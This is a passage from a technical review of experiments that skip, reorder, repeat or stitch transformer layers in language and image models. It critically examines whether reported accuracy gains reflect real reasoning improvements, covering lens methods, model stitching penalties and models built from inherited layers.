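The researchers fine-tuned the altered BERT models on each task, as is standard for BERT, so these models could partly adapt to the changes, unlike the frozen Llama models. They also ran a version of the BERT evaluation that trained only an added output layer. They tested Llama on ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, LAMBADA and WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They summarized Llama's results as the median share of above-chance performance that the altered models kept.

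Looping the parallel layers did the least damage in both models, and shuffling did only slightly more. In Llama, reversing the order came next, then running the layers in parallel once, then skipping them. Copying the central layer did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing.

Shuffling layers may do less harm than reversing them because it preserves more of the original order. On average, a random shuffle keeps half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while a reversal keeps none.

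The results for parallel layers need some care, because averaging also shrinks each layer's contribution. If $M$ layers receive the same stream $x$, their average output is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} f_l(x)$$

so each layer adds only $1/M$ of its output. Three loops bring the total back to roughly $3/M$ of what the layers would add at full strength. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to $M$, except when nearly all layers ran in parallel. They suggest that some layers contribute only once others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of a car. But the best number of loops would also grow with $M$ if looping simply restored the missing strength. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

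Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Skipping the same proportion of middle layers reduced performance by similar amounts in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the ARC training questions helped when less than 30% of the layers were missing and hurt when more were.

GSM8K and ARC scores fell fastest under most of the alterations, and GSM8K was the only test on which scores did not decline gradually when layers ran in parallel. In one problem about the total cost of three sets of clothes, the parallel version of Llama wrote the right multiplications but got the results wrong, giving 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than commonsense tasks do.

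The conclusion is plausible, but GSM8K requires long written solutions, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande only require the model to rank options. GSM8K scores also fell steeply when layers were skipped, which changes more than their order. A better test of order would compare shuffled and normally ordered layers on arithmetic questions with one-token answers.

### Compatible layers and interchangeable layers

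Skipping middle layers, shuffling them or running them in parallel tests whether they are compatible, meaning that layer $j$ can use a stream it would normally receive only after further processing. Copying one middle layer over the others tests a different claim, that they do the same thing, so that $f_i(x) \approx f_j(x)$ for the same input $x$.

The results support compatibility, because models did better with layers shuffled than with layers missing. The shuffled layers therefore still contributed something useful when they received streams from unusual depths. Sun and colleagues also compared the streams at different depths in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B and found four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, the large middle, and the last one or two. They infer that the middle layers share a representation space. The similarity alone would be weaker evidence than the shuffling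 results, because a long residual stream vector changes direction slowly whatever the layers do.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one ruined the model, which would not have happened if those layers all did the same thing. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the middle layers as somewhat uniform but not redundant.

A simple example shows why copying a layer could be worse than skipping layers. Suppose five middle layers each add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, all at right angles to one another. Skipping all five gives an error of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Replacing them with five copies of the central layer leaves out four of the vectors and adds the remaining one four extra times, for an error of $\sqrt{4 + 4^2}$, or about 4.5. For $M$ layers, the errors are $\sqrt{M}$ for skipping and $\sqrt{M(M-1)}$ for copying, so copying becomes worse relative to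 skipping as $M$ grows.

A layer doesn't add exactly the same vector each time, because its input changes. Still, measurements in Llama 2 7B fit this simplified account. Skipping five middle layers preserved the normal pattern of similarity among the remaining streams. When the model ran five copies of the central layer, the streams drifted apart from one copy to the next, and their variance was abnormal in the last two layers.

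### Repeating a block of different layers

David Noel Ng ran a block of seven middle layers twice in Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model with 80 layers, without changing any weights or skipping any layers. Each token went through 87 layer steps instead of 80, which took about 9% more computation.

In a 2026 follow-up on his blog, Ng reported that repeating a block in this way can raise accuracy. The report prompted Westerhoff and colleagues to try repeating every block of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They tested the model on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Repeating layers 18–22, counted from 0, improved accuracy the most. But when Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, the model performed worse than normal.

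A toy model shows how repeating a block can help even though copying one layer is severely harmful. The correct output is (1, 1), and the residual stream starts at (0, 0). Layer A halves the remaining error in the first entry, and layer B halves it in the second.

| Program | Output | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: A, B, A, B | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.35 |
| Repeat the last block: A, B, A, B, A, B | (0.875, 0.875) | 0.18 |
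| Copy one layer: A, A, A, A | (0.9375, 0) | 1.00 |

The repeated block makes both kinds of correction. The copied layer makes only one, so no number of copies can fix the second entry. The improvement also depends on each layer responding to the remaining error. If A and B added fixed amounts instead, a second pass could overshoot.

When a block of layers is repeated, its second pass takes the output of the first as input. If the middle layers are compatible, they can process this input, and the layers above receive something fairly close to what they usually do. Repetition can therefore be harmless or helpful, but it doesn't guarantee a gain.

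### How much a 50-question test can show

A replication with Devstral-24B, another open-weight model, raised the number of correct answers on a 50-question test from 11 to 38.

With $n$ independent questions and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 0.06 for both scores. The 95% Wilson intervals, which work better than the simple formula for small samples, are 13–35% for the original model and 63–86% for the altered one. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 54-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 71 points. Both runs presumably used the same questions, so question-by-question results would give a better interval, but sampling error can't explain a gain this large.

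Choosing the best of many configurations adds a different kind of error. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ blocks of consecutive layers, which is 820 for a 40-layer model like Devstral-24B and 3,240 for Qwen2-72B. Suppose someone tested all 820 blocks on 50 questions, and none changed the true accuracy of 22%. If the errors were independent, the best block would still typically score about 42%, an increase of 20 points from selection alone.

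So selection doesn't explain a score of 76% either, but it can exaggerate a real gain. For example, if ten configurations each had a true accuracy of 66%, the best of them would score about 76% on average. Choosing the block on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this problem.

Even a gain on fresh questions could have several causes. A score of 22% would be close to guessing if the test had four or five options per question. In that case, the original model might have known many of the answers but used the wrong format or favoured one option letter. Repeating a block could fix either fault without improving the model's reasoning.

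### Searching for a different program for each question

Ng applied one program to every question, whereas Li and colleagues (2025) searched for a separate program for each. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries small changes and spends more time on those that have led to success.

The search starts from the normal order of layers. Each step skips up to four consecutive layers or repeats a block of up to four layers. The model then answers the question with the altered program, and the search receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right. To decide where to look next, it chooses the program $P$ with the highest value of

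$$\frac{Q(P)}{v(P)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(P)}} - \lambda\frac{|P|}{N}$$

Here $Q(P)$ is the total reward from trying $P$ and its descendants, $v(P)$ is the number of those tries, and $V$ is the total number of tries. The first term favours programs that have worked, and the second favours programs with few tries. The third penalizes long programs by comparing their number of steps, $|P|$, with the model's number of layers, $N$. One time in ten, the search ignores the formula and picks an unexplored option at random. Each question gets 200 tries.

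The improvements looked large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 12.4% to 47.8% on the hardest of five levels of DART-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. The base version of OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, rose from 24.8% to 95.8% on ARC-Easy.

In the newer version of the study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Li and colleagues found similar increases in four models. On the easiest DART-Math problems, Qwen3-8B answered 42.3% correctly with its normal program. The search found a successful program for 67.1% of the problems when it could only skip layers, 70.3% when it could only repeat them, and 92.4% when it could do both. Across the four models, 71.9% of the problems solved with the normal program could also be solved with a shorter one.

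### Why the search gives an upper bound

The search knows the correct answer to every question, because its reward depends on it. Its success rate is therefore the share of questions for which at least one tested program works. This can never be lower than the accuracy of the best single program:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\pi}\,\mathbf{1}[F_\pi(q_i)=y_i] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[F_\pi(q_i)=y_i]$$

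Here $F_\pi(q_i)$ is the answer that program $\pi$ gives to question $q_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the bracketed expression is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If three programs each solve a different one of three questions, the left side is 100% and the right side is 33%. A user who doesn't know the answers can reach 100% only with a method that picks the right program for each question. The left side is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that chooses among these programs.

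On a multiple-choice test, the bound gives very little information. If each altered program picked one of four options at random, 11 independent tries would include the right answer for 95.8% of questions, the same as OLMoE's score on ARC-Easy. The search had 200 tries, though many of them would have given the same answer.

The ARC results look much like repeated guessing. All six models in the 2025 study reached the same 95.8% on ARC-Easy, although their normal scores ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. On ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions, they reached 97.4–98.2%. Because these scores don't depend on the model's ability and are higher on the harder test, they probably reflect the questions or the scoring more than anything in the layers.

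Mathematics problems are harder to solve by guessing because they have no list of options. But a program may still correct a small error by chance or make the model write a number in a form the scorer accepts. Westerhoff and colleagues had another language model judge how close each wrong answer was to the correct one. The search corrected close answers about 1.5 times as often as distant ones. The researchers suggest that most successful programs slightly adjust an answer the model had nearly reached.

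### Predicting a program without the answer

To approach this bound in practice, Li and colleagues trained a small network, the router, on successful programs from the search. The router takes only the question as input and outputs a ranked list of programs. Using the top-ranked program, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 54.6% of the easiest problems and 26.9% of the hardest, compared with 51.1% and 26.1% using the normal program. The search, scored separately on the same dataset, had found successful programs for 85.0% and 57.5%, so the router missed most of the apparent potential improvement.

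Papers on other routers report gains of a similar size. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, 2026) describes a router that also skips or repeats layers of a frozen model. The router improved accuracy on ARC and DART-Math by up to 3.4 points and saved five layers per example on average. When Li and colleagues tested Dr.LLM on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it matched the normal program on the easiest problems but scored only 18.0% on the hardest.

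In September 2026, Westerhoff and colleagues published RE-Polar, a reproduction with six models, and confirmed most of the search results. Skipping and repeating layers together beat either one alone in every model and at every difficulty. Harder problems needed repetition more often in five of the six models.

With the original prompt and search, the router improved accuracy only in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The prompt caused both models to format their answers badly, and the altered programs fixed the formatting. In every case, applying a single fixed program to all questions of a given difficulty improved accuracy more than the router did. When the researchers switched to a prompt with a worked example, which prevented the formatting failures, neither the router nor the fixed program improved accuracy in either model.

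They also trained routers in their own setup, which had a better prompt, a larger set of problems and a broader search. There, the router's first choice was the normal program for every model and difficulty level. The table gives results for problems of medium difficulty.

| Model | Normal program, also the router's first choice | One fixed program | Any of five sampled answers | Any of the router's top five programs | Search with the answer known |
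|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.0% | 14.3% | 25.2% | 24.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 37.6% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 37.1% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.2% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 91.3% |

The last three columns count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, so these scores also depend on someone picking out the right answer. In most models, the router's top five programs beat five ordinary samples, so changing the program can produce useful variety. But those five programs came from a small set that hardly depended on the question.

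Qwen3-32B was the only model where the fixed program clearly helped. The setup cut off every answer after 50 tokens, and the program made the model state its answer sooner, so the higher test score isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Some gains in the original study are not format repairs. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE had no format failure, and Westerhoff and colleagues could not reach the published router scores for either model. Their reconstruction of the original test set may not match it exactly. They can therefore explain only the gains they reproduced.

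### Fragile corrections

The programs that did correct wrong answers were easily broken. They averaged about two edits each. Westerhoff and colleagues took programs with at least two edits and undid one at a time, using cases that their search had already tested. This broke the correction 44.5% to 66.8% of the time, depending on the model. In five of the six models, the rate was about the same for easy and hard problems.

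These programs mostly stopped working after small changes and mostly didn't help on related questions, which suggests that they didn't improve the model's calculation in a general way. Only Qwen3-32B had a single edit that solved clearly more questions than the normal program. Different edits helped with different questions, so a set of 100 programs included a successful one for 71% of new test questions, while the normal program solved 28%.

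On MMLU-Pro, Westerhoff and colleagues found a more direct sign that programs can succeed by accident. They took programs that had corrected Qwen3-8B's answers and moved the options to different letters without changing the text. The programs now did worse than the normal program, whose own accuracy barely changed. Many had apparently corrected answers only by shifting the model towards the letter that happened to be right. Of the five programs that a router proposed for this test, three almost always gave the same letter. The normal program combined with four fixed letters did just as well as those five.

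Anyone who reports a gain from skipping or repeating layers can check it with little compute by specifying the answer format in the prompt and by reordering the answer options. If the gain disappears in either test, the changed layer sequence has not improved the model's reasoning.

### Loops in frozen models and what they cost

A block that runs twice also takes twice as long, so the fair comparison is with other uses of the same computation. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, made such comparisons at Microsoft. If a loop repeats $m$ of a model's $N$ layers once, the cost of each token grows by a factor of

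$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

They first looped a frozen Qwen3-8B without any training, using a method from *Training-free looped transformers*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Li and colleagues. The method takes smaller steps instead of repeating a block at full strength. If $g(x)$ is the output of the block, each step covers only a fraction $1/K$ of the distance from $x$ to $g(x)$. After $K$ steps, the method mixes the result with the ordinary output:

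$$F(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(g(x)-x\big), \qquad g^{(K)}(x) = \beta\,g(x) + (1-\beta)\,F^{K}(x)$$

Here $F^K$ means $K$ steps in a row, and $\beta$ sets the share of the ordinary output. For example, if a block starts at 0 and halves the remaining distance to 1 on each pass, one normal pass gives 0.5 and two give 0.75. With $K = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the damped loop gives 0.47, close to the single pass. Damping keeps the stream near what later layers normally receive, but it also makes the loop add much less processing than plain repetition.

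With the loop, Qwen3-8B ran 45 layers per token instead of 36. Its accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B, which took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model, scored 80.2% on MATH-500.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with loops and compared each with a model trained the same way without a loop. Only the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did better with the loop, averaging 48.3% on GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 44.2% without it. They found no significant gain at 4 or 9 billion parameters, although scores on the benchmarks could still have improved.

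Much of the difference at 0.8 billion parameters came from unfinished answers, because the small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers ended the twin's reasoning early enough to leave room for an answer, its average rose from 44% to 54%, above the looped model without this rule. When both models used the rule, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8% at equal computation. So this loop contributed something beyond finishing more answers, but a comparison without the rule would have mixed the two effects.

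These experiments do not rule out loops in general. Sukthanker and Cameron tested only a few ways to add them, and according to their review of earlier work, models that learn to loop during large-scale pretraining can make good use of extra passes. Their training-free test also used a damped loop, so it doesn't directly contradict Ng's result with plain repetition.

### Do sharp boundaries mark reasoning circuits?

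One popular interpretation of block repetition is that the layers that help when repeated form an indivisible "reasoning circuit". The main evidence is that the gain can depend on exactly where the block starts and ends. Proponents argue that if shifting the block by one layer removes the gain, the original block must have contained a complete operation and the shifted block only part of one.

Qwen3-8B has sharp boundaries between groups of layers. Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block of layers that spanned layer 6. Skipping layers after a second boundary, near layer 25, was roughly harmless. The same two boundaries appeared when they compared the model's logit-lens predictions at different depths.

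But these boundaries divide the stack into three large regions, and the top programs for mathematics problems edited many different blocks within the middle one. The boundaries therefore seem to mark places where the form of the stream changes. If a repeated block runs across layer 6, its second pass starts with a stream from the middle region, which its earliest layers can't use. This would cause a collapse whether or not any of the layers performed a complete reasoning operation.

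A sharp edge within the middle region could also have a simpler cause. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in several model families partly cancel each other's additions. If a repeated block ends between two such layers, the second pass adds the first layer's vector again without the next layer's correction. Extending the block by one layer would supply that correction, even though the pair might have nothing to do with reasoning.

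Picking the highest-scoring block also makes its edges look sharper. If two neighbouring blocks both have a true accuracy of 70%, the difference between their measured scores on 50 questions has a standard error of about 9 points, assuming independent errors. The highest-scoring of hundreds of blocks will therefore tend to have neighbours that look worse, even when all the blocks are equally good.

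The location of useful blocks also varies more than it would if every model had the same reasoning region. Sukthanker and Cameron report that Chen, Li and colleagues found the best place for a loop around the middle, at 45–60% of the depth, in nine architectures. But when Sukthanker and Cameron searched Qwen3.5 base models for the loop that gave the best predictions of reasoning text, the search selected eight layers at the start of the stack. Loops that began at layers 13–20 gave worse predictions than using no loop.

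Even the size of the blocks depends on the search method. Li and colleagues reported that 57.7% of the segments in successful programs were single layers. Westerhoff and colleagues, using their own search, found only 21–38% in five of six models. They attribute the difference mainly to Li and colleagues' search, which could change several layers at once only in its first step.

To support the claim that a block of layers is indivisible, an experimenter would have to repeat its two halves separately, shift each edge of the block, and compare all the versions on new questions. Repeating either half alone should bring no gain, while repeating the whole block should help across different answer formats and kinds of reasoning. This result would show that the layers work as a unit when they run a second time, but not which components inside them produce the gain, or that the model uses the block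 as a unit in its normal single pass.

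## Joining layers with a learned map or across models

Layers from one model often still work in a new order because they learned to use the same residual stream. Layers from two separately trained models did not, and even layers from one model can be mismatched after a large cut. Researchers then train weights at the join. If the joined model works, that training is partly responsible, and its contribution can grow with the number of weights trained. The table lists these weight counts for Llama 2 7B, calculated from the model's dimensions.

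| Kind of join | What researchers train | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing | 0 |
| Linear adapter | one matrix and one constant vector | 17 million |
| Nonlinear adapter | for example, one whole block | 202 million |
| Full healing after removing 8 of 32 blocks | everything that remains | about 5.1 billion |

Even a linear adapter can do some of the model's computation itself. Suppose one entry of the stream holds 3, another holds 4, and the model adds them ten layers later. An adapter that gives each entry a weight of 1 outputs 7 immediately, so a test at the adapter's depth would detect the sum before the model had computed it.

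### Prefix models with and without an adapter

The simplest join connects an intermediate layer to the model's own unembedding. If $x_{k+1}$ is the stream leaving block $k$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the full model and the logit lens compute

$$\text{full model:}\;\; \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_{k+1} + \sum_{l>k} f_l(x_l)\Big)W_U \qquad\quad \text{logit lens:}\;\; \mathrm{Norm}(x_{k+1})\,W_U$$

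The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero, so it is a prefix model with the layer program (1, …, k). The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. When the lens gives the right token at some depth, the information needed for that prediction is present there in a form the unembedding can use.

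When the logit lens fails, the residual stream may still hold the information in another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens produced nothing sensible before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. One possible cause is that the lens, like zero ablation, leaves out any constant that the later blocks normally add. The way the stream represents information also changes with depth.

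The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_k$ and constant $b_k$ at each depth:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(A_k x_{k+1} + b_k)\,W_U$$

Training starts from the identity matrix and minimizes the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The resulting predictions had much lower perplexity than the logit lens's and were less biased towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most depths. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

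The tuned lens is trained to match the full model's output rather than to predict the correct next token, so training does little to teach it facts that the model lacks. It can still learn to compute early what the model computes later, as in the addition example.

The researchers also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the lens, then mean-ablated each one in the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the later layers use, but it doesn't show when the model computes its answer. If the model were adding 3 and 4, erasing either number would harm both the lens and the later layers, whichever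 of them did the addition.

A model can also fail to give a correct answer that is readable at an earlier layer. The researchers gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. When they read each layer's prediction with the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. A prefix model with an adapter would have done better than the full model here.

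### Stitching and its penalty

Model stitching applies the same idea to two networks. It joins the first $l$ layers of one network, the sender $B$, to the layers above $l$ in another, the receiver $A$. Both networks stay frozen, and researchers train only an adapter $s$ between them. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s \in S}\, \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>l} \circ s \circ B_{\le l}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

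If the receiver alone misclassifies 5% of images and the joined network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or below means that the receiver works at least as well with the sender's layers as with its own. The family of adapters $S$ is deliberately limited. In transformers it usually contains linear maps applied identically to every token, and in convolutional image networks it contains maps applied identically at every position in the image.

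Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and showed that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places also worked in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed stitching into a general way to compare networks and defined the penalty above. They point out that direct joining is too strict a test because it would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

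Bansal and colleagues used image classifiers in all their experiments. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be joined at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. Joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most about 5 points. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with those from a network trained on 25,000. They conclude that successful networks tend to learn similar representations, and that more data gives better versions of the same ones.

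### Networks that fit without being alike

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that an adapter could connect a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network had high accuracy. They suspected that the adapter was producing a different input that led to similar results, rather than recreating the one the earlier layer normally receives.

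In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion by stitching networks to themselves. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. With adapters trained on the classification task, this happened for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 24% in a small vision transformer. They argue that training for accuracy pushes the adapter towards states that never normally occur in the receiver but happen to produce the right label.

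Their alternative, direct matching, ignores the labels and fits the adapter so that its output is as close as possible to the receiver's own state for the same image. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. But between separately trained vision transformers, it identified the corresponding layer only 12% of the time, compared with 10% for task-trained adapters.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raised a stronger objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits and trained one network to classify the colour and another to classify the digit. They trained an adapter on images where each digit always had its own background colour. The adapter joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers with no penalty at every depth they tried. Since one network used colour and the other used shape, a low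 penalty did not mean that they relied on the same information.

Information about shape could have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers repeated the test with plain patches of colour. A receiver that scored 99% on grey digits now sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, although the images contained no digits. Then they replaced the sender with random vectors, scattered around a different centre for each class. These vectors could also be joined successfully to the digit network. In an ImageNet photo classifier that normally scores 76%, they gave accuracies of 97–100% at later joins, but under 5% at the first two.

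Linear algebra explains much of this. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any ten chosen targets. The adapter then only has to send each cluster to a point that the receiver labels correctly, regardless of what the clusters mean. The adapters in these experiments were more restricted, because they applied the same map at every position in an image, but they were evidently flexible enough. Smith and colleagues also trained adapters that made a digit network label every 7 as an 8 and every 8 as a 9.

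Large vocabularies partly protect language models from this problem, but that protection doesn't extend to tests with four answer options. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of only 4,096 entries, so no linear map can send 32,000 arbitrary cluster centres to arbitrary targets.

### A reply based on matched inputs

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and change how the adapter is trained. They start from random noise and adjust it until the sender can barely distinguish it from a real image $x$. The altered noise $x'$ has to satisfy

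$$\frac{\|B_{\le l}(x') - B_{\le l}(x)\|}{\|B_{\le l}(x)\|} \le \rho$$

for a small tolerance $\rho$. They train the adapter on these artificial images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and measure agreement with the receiver on ordinary images. If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver should respond to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the adapter will also work on real images. If the receiver looks for something else, its responses to the artificial images are a poor guide, and the adapter fails.

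They tested this with a sender trained on images in which the colour of a single pixel revealed the class, and a receiver trained on normal images. Standard stitching and direct matching both gave the two networks high similarity scores in the deep layers, so direct matching solves the self-similarity problem but not the problem of different cues. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance, but it fell much less for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

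The method works only if the receiver supplies the targets. When the researchers used the true class labels instead, the artificial images made little difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking their measure, and that they tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to language models would be harder because prompts consist of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. An experimenter could adjust the embedding vectors instead, but these might not correspond to any text.

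### Controls for the adapter

A few simpler checks work for any kind of model:

| Control | A sign that the adapter is doing the work |
|---|---|
| Try adapters of several sizes | The score keeps rising as the adapter grows |
| Replace the sender with an untrained network | The score stays high |
| Train the adapter on deliberately shifted labels | It learns the wrong labels just as easily |
| Test on data unlike the adapter's training data | The score drops much more than the intact model's |

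Bansal and colleagues used the second control, stitching from an untrained network, and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning. This control is a useful baseline, but the colour network would pass it because its training had produced clear clusters.

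The control also shows that too much training can make the test uninformative. When Bansal and colleagues trained the receiver's layers too, the results could be similar for a trained sender and a random one. Healing a whole truncated model has the same weakness.

### Linear replacements for removed blocks

An adapter can also take the place of deleted layers within one model. If $x_l$ is the stream before a run of $n$ blocks and $x_{l+n}$ is the stream after it, a linear replacement estimates

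$$x_{l+n} \approx A x_l + b$$

Layer deletion is the special case where $A$ is the identity and $b$ is zero. If $b$ is instead the average contribution of the removed layers, the result is mean ablation. Fitting $A$ as well gives a linear replacement, which is direct matching between two depths of the same model. The tuned lens replaces all the remaining blocks at once, but it matches the model's predictions instead of its final residual stream.

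If a linear replacement works, the removed blocks may still have been doing something important. In the earlier toy model, $f_2$ adds a tenth of the stream, so multiplying by 1.1 replaces it exactly. Even a nonlinear block can look linear if the test inputs are similar to one another. The toy block $f_3$ adds $x^2$, and the straight line $4.2x - 4.41$ is a close substitute near $x = 2.1$:

| Input | $f_3$ adds | The linear substitute adds |
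|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 2.2 | 4.84 | 4.83 |
| 4.0 | 16.00 | 12.39 |

An experimenter who tested only inputs between 2 and 2.2 would conclude that the block is linear. It would be a similar mistake to fit a replacement for a language model's block on Wikipedia articles and test it only on other Wikipedia articles.

Su and colleagues replaced the layers they removed with fitted linear maps, but Llama-3.1-8B still fell almost to chance on MMLU when a perplexity search selected some of its middle layers for removal. The maps evidently could not do what those layers did for exam questions, although a map fitted on other text might do better.

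### Small stand-ins for a large model

In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) provide an unusually good test of what training at a cut changes. They wanted to connect an image encoder to a large Llama model without running the whole model during training. They built a smaller surrogate by replacing a long run of layers with a single trained nonlinear adapter, then trained the encoder to work with the frozen surrogate. They plugged the encoder into the full Llama model, which had never received images, with no further training.

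The table shows accuracy on SEED-Bench, a set of four-option questions about images and video, along with the surrogate's own MMLU score. Layer numbering starts at 0. Encoders trained directly with the full 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored 54.2% and 57.5%, respectively.

| Full model | Layers replaced | Remaining early layers | Surrogate on MMLU | Encoder with surrogate | Encoder with full model |
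|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1–11 | frozen | 26.6% | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3B | 16–26 | frozen | 58.9% | 53.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3B | 16–26 | partly or fully retrained | 56.9% | 59.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6–30 | frozen | 25.5% | 25.8% | 30.9% |
| Llama 8B | 12–30 | frozen | 25.4% | 26.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama 8B | 17–30 | frozen | 66.8% | 55.4% | 56.1% |

In the third row, retraining the early layers along with the new block improved the surrogate on most text benchmarks and all the reported image benchmarks, but the encoder then worked much less well with the original Llama. A researcher who tested only the surrogate would have missed that healing had moved its layers away from the original model.

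The opposite happened when layers 12–30 of Llama 8B were missing. The surrogate did no better than guessing on exam questions, yet an encoder trained with it worked fairly well in the full model. A truncated model's performance is therefore a poor guide to how closely its layers still match the original.

When the early layers stay frozen, the same image features produce an identical stream at the cut in the surrogate and in the full model. Successful transfer then depends on whether the original later layers can use that stream. This fits Yue and colleagues' proposal that early layers combine tokens into concepts and later ones settle on a prediction. But the encoder feeds its output into the bottom of the stack, so it may have learned to produce vectors that the early layers can process like words. That would explain why those layers had to stay intact, even if there is no sharp division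 into phases.

Yue and colleagues applied the logit lens to 300 text samples and cut the model at the depth where its predictions began to converge. For Llama 70B this was around layer 40, which gave a surrogate with 37 billion parameters. An encoder trained with the surrogate did slightly better on most tests in the full model than in the surrogate. Starting from this encoder reduced the total training time for a vision model from 34.8 to 19.2 hours on 128 processors.

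### Models started from inherited layers

Other projects keep some layers from a large model and then train all the weights. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) describes Inheritune, which starts a small GPT-2 model from the early layers of a larger one. These models needed about half as many training steps as models of the same size trained from scratch to reach the same validation loss. Models trained from scratch did not catch up with the versions based on GPT-2 Medium and Large, even with twice as many steps. Inheritune also did better than stacking, another way of starting from existing layers.

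*PanGu-π Pro* (2024) selects layers from anywhere in a large model, based on how much damage skipping them causes, and then selects important neurons within those layers. The small model again had a lower training loss than one that started from random weights.

The benefit of reusing trained layers may come from what the layers learned, or partly from the suitable size and spread of their weights. Comparing models initialized from early layers, from late layers, and from early layers with shuffled weights would help separate these explanations.

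### Goliath-120B

Goliath-120B is a large language model that joins layers from two models without an adapter. OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023), a listing page, gives its release date as 10 November 2023. Its maker, alpindale, in *Goliath 120B*, combined Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, and mentions no training after the merge. Assuming that the upper limit of each published range is excluded, the layer program is as follows, with X for Xwin and E for Euryale:

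X0–15, E8–23, X17–31, E25–39, X33–47, E41–55, X49–63, E57–71, X65–79

This adds up to 137 layers, which fits the 118 billion parameters on the model card. At every join, the layer order jumps back seven or eight layers from where it would normally continue. Goliath runs all 80 original depths at least once and 57 of them twice, once with each parent's weights. It is therefore much like a model that repeats its own layers, except that the second pass uses slightly different weights.

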